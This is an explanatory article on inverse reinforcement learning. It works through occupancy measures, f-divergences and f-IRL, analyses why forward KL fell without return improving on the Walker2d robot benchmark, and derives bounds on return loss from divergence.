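# When matching an expert's behaviour stops improving task return in inverse reinforcement learning

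## How a learner infers a goal by matching an expert's behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning, a learner infers a goal from examples of someone pursuing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to everything an agent might do, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. IRL starts from recordings of an expert and searches for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, usually while also training an imitator of the expert. It suits tasks that people perform easily but would struggle to write down as a formula. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give walking and driving as examples, and add that even inserting a peg takes a non-trivial reward function when the robot works from camera images.

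Many reward functions fit any given set of demonstrations, and some of them would lead to different behaviour in situations the expert never met. A program also can't check its guess against the true reward, because in the cases that motivate IRL nobody has written that reward down. Many methods therefore measure the difference between the expert's behaviour and the imitator's, and train until it is small. The imitator does not necessarily get better at the task as this difference shrinks.

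### Return and occupancy measure

The usual model divides time into steps. At each step the agent is in some state (for a robot, its joint angles and speeds), takes an action (the torques of its motors), receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the task's true rewards over that episode. Theoretical work often shrinks later rewards by a discount factor, but the benchmark scores below are plain sums.

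Intuitively, a policy's occupancy measure is how frequently each state-action pair comes up when the policy runs for infinitely many episodes (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019, *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*). Here p(s, a) denotes the expert's frequencies and q(s, a) the learner's. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use a version that gives later steps less weight, and they draw on an older theorem that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. A learner that matches the expert's state-action frequencies exactly therefore has the same policy as the expert. The theorem does not apply to methods that match only states, because two different policies can visit the same states equally often.

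Return and occupancy measure are tied together by simple algebra. Suppose every episode lasts exactly T steps, and let Pₜ(s, a) be the probability that the learner is in state s and takes action a at step t. Then:

expected return = Σ over t, s, a of Pₜ(s, a) × r(s, a)

The reward r(s, a) does not depend on t, so the sum over time can go first. Adding Pₜ(s, a) over all T steps gives the expected number of visits to that pair, which is T × q(s, a). Hence:

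expected return = T × Σ over s, a of q(s, a) × r(s, a)

Return is the length of the episode times the average reward under the occupancy measure. A policy that earns 3 on 60% of its steps and 1 on the rest averages 2.2 per step, so over 1,000 steps its return is 2,200. Ghasemipour and colleagues state this identity only for episodes of equal length, but in many robot tasks episode length varies.

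The identity holds for any reward function, which is the main reason for matching behaviour. If q equals p, the learner and the expert have the same return under the true reward, even though the learner was never given that reward function. Gleave and Toyer describe a weaker requirement that also gives equal returns when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and energy use. In that case, the learner only needs to match the expert's expected total of each feature.

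### The loop

*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) gives the standard procedure in a few lines of pseudocode. Without the paper's own additions, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and store the states and actions it goes through.
2. Draw one batch of state-action pairs from the demonstrations and one from the learner's own record.
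3. Adjust the learned reward so that it rises on the expert's batch and falls on the learner's.
4. Retrain the policy by reinforcement learning on the adjusted reward.
5. Go back to the start.

Step 3 is easiest to follow when the reward is a table with one entry per state-action pair, as in a toy problem that Wu and Choudhury use. A pair's entry gains 0.01 each time the pair appears in the expert's data and loses 0.01 each time it appears in the learner's. If a pair accounts for 30 of every 100 expert samples and 10 of every 100 learner samples, its entry rises by 0.2 for every 100 samples taken from each. Retraining then favours policies that visit the pair more often. Once the learner visits the pair as often as the expert does, the gains and losses cancel and the entry stops changing.

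Ho and Ermon proved that IRL is the mathematical dual of occupancy matching. The learned reward corresponds to the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the constraint that the policy visit each state-action pair as often as the expert does. With no further restriction on the reward, the resulting policy matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Their formulation also includes an entropy term, which favours policies that choose actions more randomly and so breaks ties.

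Exact matching is useless in practice because demonstrations are finite. In a large environment they omit nearly every state-action pair, so an exact match would bar the learner from all of those pairs for lack of data. Practical methods replace the exact-match requirement with a penalty that grows as the learner's state-action distribution moves away from the expert's. This penalty is a surrogate objective, which the algorithm optimises in place of the return it cannot observe.

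### Discriminators, and rewards that move

Neither p nor q is available as a formula; the program has only samples. A discriminator gets round this. It is a classifier that receives state-action pairs from both sources and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert. Trained on equal amounts of each, the best possible classifier outputs D = p / (p + q), and rearranging gives D / (1 − D) = p / q. Where the expert's density is 0.3 and the learner's is 0.1, D is 0.75 and the ratio is 3. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, high on the learner's data, and treat it as a cost. Later papers mostly use the convention here.)

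Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) builds on this classifier, called the discriminator. It alternates small updates to the discriminator and the policy, and the policy earns more reward where the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. This avoids the computationally intensive step in the loop above, a full round of reinforcement learning inside every reward update. Methods of this kind are called adversarial imitation learning.

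The formula that turns D into a reward determines which divergence the policy reduces. In the convention used here, GAIL's reward is −log(1 − D). Ho and Ermon show that, with an optimal discriminator, GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus an entropy term, and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) states the same objective. In *Learning from Observation* (2025), Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues say instead that GAIL minimises reverse KL. But the reward they derive is log D − log(1 − D), which Ghasemipour and colleagues associate with a later method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), so Ho and Ermon's derivation is the better guide to GAIL's objective.

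GAIL's reward also differs in kind from the reward IRL traditionally looks for. It compares the expert with the learner's current policy, so it changes whenever the policy changes. When the policy matches the expert, D is one half everywhere and every action earns the same reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as IRL because GAIL recovers no reward function. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two kinds of reward by whether a new policy, trained from scratch on the final reward, would come to behave like the expert. A fixed reward meets this criterion and can be reused. In a case they report, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run and then had two legs disabled. The policy from GAIL scored −29.9 on the damaged body, whereas a new policy trained on a reward from maximum-entropy IRL scored 145.5. Training on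 the true reward gave 315.5.

### Three ways to measure the difference

Most of the penalties in this literature belong to one family, the f-divergences. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and define:

D_f(p‖q) = Σ q × f(p / q)

The sum runs over all states, or all state-action pairs. It is zero when the distributions are equal, and f sets the price of each kind of mismatch. Three members matter here:

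- **Forward KL**, with f(u) = u log u, comes to Σ p log(p / q). It averages over the expert's states.
- **Reverse KL**, with f(u) = −log u, comes to Σ q log(q / p). It averages over the learner's states.
- **Jensen-Shannon** compares both distributions with their midpoint m = (p + q) / 2 and comes to Σ p log(p / m) + Σ q log(q / m). Many texts halve this.

A made-up example with three states, A, B and C, shows how far they can disagree. The expert splits its time between A and B and rarely enters C. One learner spreads its time over all three states, and the other stays almost entirely in A.

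| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide learner | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Narrow learner | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

The wide learner is closer to the expert under forward KL, and the narrow learner is closer under reverse KL. The narrow learner rarely visits B, which alone adds 0.49 × log(0.49 / 0.04), or 1.23, to its forward KL. The wide learner spends time in C, which adds 0.40 × log(0.40 / 0.02), or 1.20, to its reverse KL. Negative terms elsewhere bring the totals down. Forward KL is called mode-covering because it mainly penalises missing what the expert does, and reverse KL is called mode-seeking because it mainly penalises doing what the expert does not.

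If A and B each give a reward of 1 per step, C gives none, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the expert and the narrow learner both get a return of 980 and the wide learner gets 600. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow learner, so it favours the learner with the higher return. If only B gives a reward, the expert gets 490, the wide learner 300 and the narrow learner 40, and now forward KL favours the learner with the higher return. The divergences are the same in both cases because they don't depend on the reward r.

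### Walker2d

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from simulated robots, including Walker2d, which recurs below. It is a two-legged figure with a torso and six motorised joints, and it moves only in a vertical plane. According to *Walker2D*, Gym's documentation page for older releases, the policy receives 17 numbers: the torso's height and tilt, the six joint angles, and nine velocities, including the torso's forward speed. By default, these numbers do not include the distance travelled.

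The reward at each step has three parts:

- forward speed, in metres per second;
- a bonus of 1 for staying upright;
- a control cost of 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques.

Each torque lies between −1 and 1, so the control cost never exceeds 0.006 a step and hardly affects the total. An episode ends after 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds each, or sooner if the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2 metres or it tilts more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees).

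Gymnasium's *Walker2D* page for the current version gives the same rules and default weights. It also lists two changes since version 2, which Ni and colleagues used, as did Wu and Choudhury. Both feet now have the same friction, whereas the right foot used to slide more, and a robot that has just fallen no longer receives the upright bonus. Scores from different versions are therefore not strictly comparable.

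Wu and Choudhury's expert demonstrations on Walker2d average a return of about 5,284. For a robot that stays up for all 1,000 steps, that means running at roughly 4.3 metres per second. A robot that stood still for the whole episode would collect about 1,000. So would one that ran at the expert's speed and fell after 200 steps, although its average reward per step would equal the expert's. Because episode length on Walker2d depends on the policy, the relationship between return and average reward has to take that length into account.

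Researchers can measure the return in these benchmarks because the simulator computes the true reward at every step. Ho and Ermon first trained their experts on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning and recorded demonstrations. They then withheld the reward from the imitators and used it only to evaluate them. Ni and colleagues did the same on Walker2d. Outside such benchmarks there is no true reward to check against, and a designer would see only the divergence between the imitator's behaviour and the expert's.

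Benchmark results give some reason for confidence in matching. With four demonstrations on the Walker task, Ghasemipour and colleagues obtained a return of 1,804 from behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each recorded state but does not try to match the states the expert visits. Their version of AIRL, which minimises reverse KL, reached 3,979, and a forward KL variant reached 4,297. They had suspected that mode-seeking divergences such as reverse KL would suit imitation better, but the experiments did not settle the question. They note that with enough tuning either method can beat the other.

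These scores are from the end of training and don't show what happens during it. Equal occupancy measures guarantee equal return, but a learner with finite data and a limited network doesn't match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. As it trains, it can reduce the divergence in regions that account for much of the reward or almost none. Wu and Choudhury found a case on Walker2d in which forward KL improved but return did not. The question is when reducing the divergence also improves return.

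## Forward KL on Walker2d, where the objective improved and the return did not

Wu and Choudhury wanted to reduce the time IRL needs in the simulator, not to find a case where imitation improves and return does not. They tried two changes to the inner reinforcement-learning loop on several existing algorithms. One was Ni and colleagues' f-IRL, which directly minimises a chosen f-divergence. An experimenter can estimate that divergence while the robot learns and plot it beside the return.

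### How f-IRL lowers a divergence by changing a reward

f-IRL compares states only. Its learned reward r_θ(s) is a neural network with weights θ that receives the state and ignores the action. On Walker2d this restriction costs very little, because the state contains the information for everything in the true reward except the tiny control cost.

Each setting of θ has a best policy, in the maximum-entropy sense: the policy earns the learned reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for acting randomly. That policy visits states with frequencies q(s), so the divergence from the expert's frequencies p(s) depends on θ, but only by way of the policy. Ni and colleagues worked out exactly how the divergence responds to a small change in θ:

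∇_θ D_f = (1 / αT) × Cov[ Σₜ h(p(sₜ) / q(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇_θ r_θ(sₜ) ], where h(u) = f(u) − u f′(u)

The covariance is taken over the learner's trajectories, each T steps long. The sum over h measures how a trajectory's states compare with the expert's. The other sum measures how much changing each weight would change the reward collected along that trajectory. For forward KL, h(u) is −u. If raising a weight tends to raise the reward on trajectories with many expert-like states, gradient descent raises that weight, and the next policy is more likely to produce such trajectories. A discriminator trained on states provides the ratio p / q.

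The choice of divergence enters only through h. Constants have no effect on a covariance, so the table leaves them out:

| Ratio p / q at a state | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL: −u | −0.001 | −0.01 | −1 | −10 | −100 |
| Reverse KL: −log u | 6.9 | 4.6 | 0 | −2.3 | −4.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon: −log(1 + u) | −0.001 | −0.01 | −0.69 | −2.4 | −4.6 |

A lower entry means a stronger push to raise the reward there. Reverse KL gives different values to states that the expert rarely visits and states that it almost never visits, while forward KL gives them nearly the same value. At high ratios, the push from forward KL grows in direct proportion to how badly the learner is missing a state. Jensen-Shannon behaves like forward KL at low ratios and like reverse KL at high ones.

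Ni and colleagues depart from the exact formula in two ways. First, they compute the covariance over an equal mixture of learner and expert trajectories, because early in training the learner's own trajectories contain too few expert-like states for the covariance to be very informative. This biases the gradient until the learner matches the expert. Second, they train the policy only a little further in each round, starting from the previous policy. The formula assumes that the policy is optimal for the current reward, but training it to optimality after every reward update would take too long.

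With these shortcuts, f-IRL reached about 90% of the expert's return on Walker2d, averaged over three independent training runs with different random seeds, so matching states can produce a good runner on this task.

### Expert data inside the inner loop

The inner loop uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm with two kinds of network. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. The actor is the policy, and SAC trains it to choose actions with high estimated Q-values. Both learn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions between states.

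In ordinary f-IRL the buffer holds only the learner's own transitions. The reward network has trained on the demonstrations, but the policy has to find the rewarding states by trial and error. Wu and Choudhury's expert replay bootstrapping (ERB) fills half of each of the policy's training batches with the expert's transitions and scores them with the current learned reward, as it does the learner's. In their tests, batches with 25%, 50% or 75% expert data showed no consistent difference, but batches with no expert data or only expert data did worse. They suggest that all-expert batches fail because nothing lowers the critic's values for states outside the demonstrations.

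Wu and Choudhury used a toy problem to test whether ERB does more than behavioural cloning. The problem is a branching tree in which the expert always goes left and the learner makes a random move 20% of the time. The learner with ERB could recover from wrong moves, but behavioural cloning could not, because the demonstrations contain none.

Expert Q bootstrapping (EQB) goes on top of ERB and changes the critic. SAC trains Q(s, a) towards a target: the reward now, plus the discounted value V(s′) of the next state. It estimates that value from an action ã that the current policy picks:

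V(s′) = Q(s′, ã) − α log π(ã | s′)

The second term is the bonus for randomness. When the policy is still poor, ã is a poor action, so the target is too low even for states in the middle of an excellent run. But the demonstrations record what the expert did next. Call that action a_E. For expert transitions, EQB replaces the value with

V_EQB(s′) = α log[ exp(Q(s′, a_E) / α) + exp(Q(s′, ã) / α) ]

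This is a soft maximum of the two Q values. If α = 1 and the Q values are 50 for the expert's action and 46 for the policy's, the soft maximum is 50.02, whereas the SAC target would start from 46. Wu and Choudhury derive it from a hypothetical meta-policy that chooses between the two actions with optimal probabilities and receives an entropy bonus for the choice. The learner's own transitions keep the standard target.

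In the toy tree, Wu and Choudhury lowered the actor's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 while keeping the critic's fixed. EQB sped up learning a great deal when the actor lagged behind the critic, but helped less when the actor kept up.

### The speed-ups and the exception

Wu and Choudhury built their main experiments on Ni and colleagues' code and used the same four simulated robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant. They ran five seeds per setting. Each iteration trains the policy for 5,000 simulator steps, and the reward update needs another 10,000 steps of learner behaviour.

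Their baseline was maximum-entropy IRL (MaxEntIRL), which follows the standard loop and uses no density ratio. The table gives the number of iterations needed to reach 70% of the expert's return:

| Task | MaxEntIRL | With ERB | With ERB and EQB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 |
| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 |

On Walker2d, 70% of expert return is about 3,700. The baseline took 1.48 million policy-training steps to reach it, and the version with both additions took 440,000. The version with both additions reached 90% of expert return in 98 iterations, while the baseline had not reached it after 438.

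They repeated the tests on f-IRL with forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon. Without ERB or EQB, the three variants and MaxEntIRL all performed about equally well. ERB and EQB clearly raised the return on all four robots under reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon, but on only three under forward KL. On the fourth, Walker2d, EQB lowered the forward KL but did not raise the return.

Wu and Choudhury report this result in a few sentences and two sets of curves, without giving numbers for the size of either effect. They suspect a mismatch between forward KL and return on Walker2d, and say that the two are highly correlated on the other robots.

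### What could have separated them

By itself, the suspicion of a mismatch mostly restates the result. An explanation has to account for why the return stalled only when forward KL was used with EQB on Walker2d. Forward KL without EQB was no worse than the other objectives, and with EQB it worked on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. EQB also worked on Walker2d with every other objective.

Forward KL only lightly penalises time spent in states the expert never enters. Suppose a learner spends a share ε of its time in such states and divides the rest exactly as the expert does. Its forward KL is −log(1 − ε), which is 0.22 when ε is 20% and 0.69 when ε is 50%. Its reverse KL is infinite in both cases. A learner could therefore reduce a large forward KL to below 0.7 by learning to pass through every phase of the expert's stride, and still stumble half the time. This is probably the most natural way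 to make Wu and Choudhury's suspicion specific.

Jensen-Shannon fits this account poorly. The function h(u) also gives the rate at which a divergence changes when the learner spends slightly more time in a state. Shifting time from a state the expert almost never visits to one where the two frequencies match lowers forward KL at a rate of about 1 and Jensen-Shannon at about 0.69. By this measure, Jensen-Shannon pushes the learner out of useless states no harder than forward KL does, yet EQB worked with it on Walker2d.

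Forward KL stands out for the weight it puts on states the learner is missing. At a ratio of 100, the pull towards a missed state is 100 times as strong as the pull towards a matched one, compared with about 7 times for Jensen-Shannon. So the leniency may matter mainly in relative terms, because while the learner is still badly missing some states, forward KL gives it little incentive to correct anything else.

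All three f-IRL variants mix expert trajectories into the covariance, which biases the gradient, so the bias can't be the whole explanation. But it is much larger for forward KL. The ratio p / q always averages 1 over the learner's states, but its average over the expert's states has no upper limit. For the narrow learner in the earlier three-state example, that average is 6.3, nearly all of it from state B, where the ratio is about 12. The average of log(p / q) over the same expert states is only 0.91. Expert trajectories therefore add large values to forward KL's covariance and moderate ones to the other two.

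Discriminator errors add to the problem. An output of 0.99 implies a ratio of 99, and an output of 0.999 implies 999. This small change in confidence multiplies forward KL's term by about ten, whereas the logarithm of the ratio only rises from 4.6 to 6.9. A few easily recognised expert states could therefore dominate the reward.

A theoretical result also suggests that the problem lies in estimation rather than in the divergence itself. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* that f-IRL with forward KL and a state-only reward is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the expert's behaviour, which is also MaxEntIRL's aim. If the two methods followed the same gradient, EQB's success with MaxEntIRL on Walker2d would mean that something in f-IRL's approximations was at fault.

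The equivalence looks too strong, however. In one-step episodes, the covariance reduces to the expert's average reward gradient minus the learner's, which is MaxEntIRL's update. In longer episodes, the covariance also pairs the ratio at each step with the reward gradient at every other step of the trajectory, so the two updates can point in different directions. The argument therefore gives more reason to suspect the approximations, but it doesn't rule out forward KL as a cause.

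EQB's derivation includes a term for the randomness of the policy's continuous actions, which Wu and Choudhury dropped because performance improved without it. They also set α to 1 in the value target for expert states, where the original code uses 0.2. When the expert's action and the policy's action have the same Q value, the target is that value plus α log 2. This adds 0.69 at each step, compared with 0.14 at the original α. Over a long run of demonstrated states, with a discount factor of 0.99, these bonuses could add up to about 69 points of value unrelated to the learned reward.

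A critic trained this way would value demonstrated states partly because they were demonstrated. Wu and Choudhury regard moving the learner towards expert states as the purpose of the method. This should lower forward KL, which measures how well the learner covers those states, but it could do so even if the learned reward is poor.

Wu and Choudhury checked whether the larger entropy weight accounted for EQB's gains. Using α = 1 with ERB alone did not match EQB and in some cases hurt performance badly, so the gains came from something else. They did not tune the weight for forward KL. They changed the one setting that selects the objective in the code from Ni and colleagues and left the other hyperparameters unchanged.

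EQB used this target in the successful Walker2d runs as well, so again it can't be the only cause. A combination looks more plausible. Forward KL gives outsized weight to missed expert states, EQB adds value to demonstrated ones, and both effects favour covering the demonstrated states over avoiding others. This fits the pattern on Walker2d better than any of its parts alone, but it doesn't explain why the same thing didn't happen on the other three robots.

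One difference between the tasks is how an episode ends, which matters because a robot that falls early can still have visited states much like the expert's. A later section covers episode length.

### Whether the divergence really fell

It is also possible that the true forward KL did not improve. Wu and Choudhury could only estimate it from samples. They label their curves "approximate" and do not name an estimator.

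Ni and colleagues credit part of their estimation file to the *Non-parametric Entropy Estimation Toolbox*, a small Python package that includes a KL estimator for continuous variables. For Reacher, a simulated arm, they describe a nearest-neighbour estimate that uses the third-closest point. Judging by the code's history, the Walker2d curves probably come from the same method.

The standard version of that method works as follows. For each of n expert states, find the distance aᵢ to the third-nearest other expert state and the distance bᵢ to the third-nearest of m learner states. Where the learner goes as often as the expert, the two distances are similar. Where it seldom goes, bᵢ is larger. Then:

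estimated forward KL = (d / n) × Σᵢ log(bᵢ / aᵢ) + log(m / (n − 1))

Here d is the number of dimensions, 17 for Walker2d's full state. Because d multiplies the sum, small errors in distance become large errors in the estimate. If every bᵢ is 10% too large, the estimate rises by 17 × log 1.1, or 1.6. In the three-state example, the forward KL of the good and bad learners differed by only 0.49.

Two features of a running robot make such errors likely. Successive states are 0.008 seconds apart, so an expert state's closest neighbours are often the moments just before and after it in the same run. That makes aᵢ small and the estimate high. The joints of a running figure also move together in a repeating cycle, and the toolbox's own page warns that its non-parametric estimators "fare poorly for variables with strong relationships". (The warning cites work on mutual information, a different quantity,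 so it applies to KL only by analogy.)

But an error of the same size in every run would cancel when methods are compared, so the error can produce a false improvement only if it changes when EQB is switched on. It might change, because EQB affects which states the learner visits and how tightly they cluster, and the estimate depends on both. However, HalfCheetah's state also has 17 numbers, and there the estimated divergence and the return improved together, so high dimension alone is not enough to explain the mismatch on Walker2d.

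A faulty nearest-neighbour estimate of forward KL would distort the graph but not change the robot's behaviour, because f-IRL trains on the discriminator's ratios. If the true forward KL never fell, there was no disconnect between the objective and the return, but EQB's failure on Walker2d under forward KL would still need another explanation.

### How much one anomaly can support

Wu and Choudhury tested EQB with four objectives on four robots, and it improved return in fifteen of the sixteen settings. The one exception was run with only five seeds, so it might be systematic or it might come from a couple of unlucky seeds. If two of the five learners never learned to run and the other three did well, the average return would fall by about 40%, and the average curve would look much the same as if all five had become mediocre.

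The claim that forward KL and return are highly correlated on the other robots also needs care. Wu and Choudhury give no coefficient, and one computed along a training curve would be weak evidence, because almost any two quantities that improve during training are correlated. It would be more useful to compare seeds at the same iteration and check whether the runs with lower divergence also had higher return. It is also unclear whether the two curves describe the same behaviour. The appendix plots the divergence alongside returns from a deterministic policy, which acts without random noise, but does not specify whether the states used for the divergence came from noise-free runs.

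The result supports only the claim that, on one robot and under one objective, an estimate of the divergence improved while the return did not. This is mathematically possible because a falling but nonzero forward KL bounds return only loosely. The result does not identify a cause or show that forward KL is a bad objective for Walker2d, where it did as well as the other objectives until EQB was introduced.

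Tests that need fairly little compute could distinguish between the explanations. If the learner was spending its time in useless states, reverse KL computed on the same trajectories should have stayed high while forward KL fell. If the value target was the cause, setting α back to 0.2 or restoring the missing entropy term should recover the return. If the mixed gradient was the cause, training only on the learner's trajectories in a late phase should help. Applying a second KL estimator to fresh expert runs would show whether the improvement in forward KL was real. Wu and Choudhury report none of these tests in their paper, which has only one version, dated 4 February 2024.

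Later work has not filled the gap. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper with the same first author, reports that ERB reaches 90% of expert return on Walker2d in 207 iterations. Its iteration counts for Walker2d and the other three robots match those in the original paper, so this is not an independent replication. It then presents a different way of speeding up the inner loop, in which the critic gives low values to behaviour far from the available data.

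*Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses the original f-IRL code on Walker2d, but with reverse KL and with the learned reward added to an external one. Chen and colleagues reran f-IRL as a baseline and got a far lower return on Walker2d than Ni and colleagues had, which matters for ranking methods. They compared returns but did not track forward KL, so it is unclear from their rerun whether forward KL again improved while the return did not.

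## What a small divergence guarantees about return

A theorem bounds how much return a learner can lose when its behaviour differs from the expert's by a given amount. This bound is a common justification for training a learner to minimise a divergence, but it is useful only when the divergence is very small. At larger divergences, return can go up or down as the divergence shrinks.

### From occupancy to return

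When every episode lasts T steps, return is T times the average reward under the occupancy measure. Subtracting the learner's return from the expert's gives:

return gap = T × Σ (p − q) × r

Because p and q both sum to 1, adding a constant to every reward leaves the gap unchanged. So let the lowest reward be 0 and the highest R, the range. The gap is largest when the reward is R wherever the expert spends more time than the learner, and 0 everywhere else. The expert's total surplus of time in those places is the total variation distance:

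TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p − q|

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For any reward with range R, therefore:

return gap ≤ T × R × TV(p, q)

In the earlier three-state example, the total variation distance between the narrow learner and the expert is 0.45. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 1,000 steps, the learner's return can be at most 450 below the expert's. The gap is exactly 450 when only state B gives a reward, and zero when A and B give the same reward.

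Most of the algorithms in this literature reduce KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that TV ≤ √(KL / 2), with KL in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. Hence:

return gap ≤ T × R × √(KL / 2)

Total variation is symmetric, so the bound holds for both forward and reverse KL. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, derive it for both with discounted rewards, where 1 / (1 − γ) replaces T and γ is the discount factor. Their bound contains 2R_max because their rewards range from −R_max to R_max. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has r_max instead because its rewards range from 0 to r_max, so the two bounds agree.

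The discounted version gives little weight to the later part of a long episode. With γ = 0.99, the steps after the 500th together account for about 0.7% of the total. A robot that copied the expert perfectly for 500 steps and then stood still would have a discounted distance of at most 0.007, but on Walker2d it would lose about 40% of the undiscounted return that benchmarks report.

### The bound in numbers

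In a hypothetical robot task similar to Walker2d, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the reward at each step is between 0 and 6, and the expert's return is 5,284, the average return of Wu and Choudhury's demonstrations.

| KL (nats) | Largest TV | Largest loss | Return guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0155 | 0.088 | 528 | 4,756 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1,342 | 3,942 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 3,000 | 2,284 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 4,243 | 1,041 |
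| 1.55 | 0.88 | 5,282 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | everything | 0 |

The bound guarantees that the learner loses less than 10% of the return only if the KL divergence is below about 0.016 nats. Above about 1.55 nats, the bound no longer rules out losing the whole return.

The bound from Pinsker's inequality somewhat overestimates the possible loss of return, but a sharper inequality would not change the conclusion much. Suppose the expert earns a reward of 6 on 88% of its steps and 0 on the rest, and the learner visits the same two kinds of state in different proportions. The learner loses 10% of the return at a forward KL of 0.027 and 87% at 1.55.

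These thresholds are also small compared with the error in measuring KL. In the nearest-neighbour method described earlier, distances that are 10% too large raise the KL estimate for Walker2d by 1.6 nats, which is more than the range of KL over which the bound guarantees anything.

### Lower divergence with lower return

The bound guarantees a minimum return but does not rank policies whose returns exceed it. When the KL divergence falls from 3 nats to 1, the guaranteed return rises from 0 to 1,041, but the learner's actual return may already have been far higher.

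For example, suppose one learner behaves exactly like the expert 5% of the time and otherwise runs just as fast with a gait the expert never uses. Its forward KL is −log 0.05, or 3 nats, and its return is 5,284. A second learner behaves like the expert 37% of the time and otherwise stands still, earning 1 per step. Its forward KL is 1 nat and its return is about 2,580. Training that turned the first learner into the second would halve the return even though it reduced the divergence by two thirds.

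A learner can match the expert's return even when their state distributions are as far apart as possible. In the current version of Walker2d, both feet have the same friction, so swapping the left and right legs doesn't change the reward. If the expert always pushes off harder with its right foot, a learner with the mirrored gait earns the same return but may never enter any of the expert's states. If it never does, the total variation distance is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite.

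The correlation between forward KL and return that Wu and Choudhury report on the other three robots therefore comes from the policies their training runs passed through, not from the theorem. A change to the algorithm, such as EQB, can take training through policies where the correlation fails. Their Walker2d result would contradict the bound only if the return had ended up below the guaranteed minimum.

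### What the bound assumes

For the bound to cover the whole return, the reward must depend only on what the learner matches. f-IRL matches states, so the bound does not cover the part of the reward that depends on actions. That part is tiny on Walker2d, but it could be most of the reward on a task where fuel is the main expense. The reward or the expert's choices may also depend on something the learner can't see. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) notes that the learner then cannot evaluate the functions it is supposed to match.

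Matching the expert's actions in the expert's own states, as behavioural cloning does, gives a much weaker guarantee than matching its occupancy measure. Xu and colleagues describe a task in which the first action leads permanently to a reward of either 1 or −1 per step. The expert chooses the better outcome 90% of the time and the learner 85%. With γ = 0.99, the KL between their actions, averaged over the expert's states, is only about 0.0001 nats, because the first step makes up 1% of the discounted time. Yet the learner's return is an eighth lower than the expert's. The KL between their occupancy measures is about 0.011 nats, a hundred times larger, because it also includes the difference in the states they reach afterwards. In the worst case, the loss in return grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), for a given error in the actions, but only in proportion to the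 horizon for a given error in the occupancy measure.

The fixed-horizon bound also requires all episodes to be the same length, which isn't the case if they end when a robot falls (a later section covers this), and it applies only to the average return. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, point out that matching occupancy ignores the expert's attitude to risk. An expert who decides at the start of each episode whether to play safe or gamble can have the same occupancy measure as one who keeps switching within episodes, but a very different spread of returns.

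Learning in a model of the environment adds another error. *DITTO* (DeMoss, Duckworth and colleagues, 2023) trains an imitator inside a learned model of Atari games and uses a bound of this kind to justify matching the expert in that model. The bound has an extra term, α × R_max / (1 − γ)², where α is the largest total variation error in the model's predictions of the next state. If γ is 0.99 and α is 1%, this term alone equals the largest return possible with rewards between 0 and R_max. The bound then guarantees nothing, so the evidence for the method has to come from its scores in the games.

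### Finite demonstrations and moment matching

The bound applies to the true distributions p and q, but an algorithm has only samples from them. In a continuous state space, two finite samples almost never share a point, so the KL divergence between their empirical distributions is infinite and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum, even when both samples come from the same policy. A flexible enough discriminator can memorise the demonstrations and separate the two samples perfectly, which gives the same result.

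One remedy is to limit the functions that may be used to tell the expert from the learner. For a chosen class F, define:

distance = the largest value, over all f in F, of (expert's average f − learner's average f)

Mathematicians call this an integral probability metric. When F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, it is the total variation distance. When F contains every function whose slope never exceeds 1, it is the Wasserstein distance, which the next section covers.

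*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) analyses imitation as moment matching. A moment is the average value of some function, and the learner tries to match the expert's moments for every function in a class that contains the true reward. The gap in true return therefore cannot exceed the largest gap over the class. The paper treats training as a game in which a discriminator picks the function on which the learner and the expert differ most. With rewards between −1 and 1, a learner within ε of the game's solution loses at most 2εT in return.

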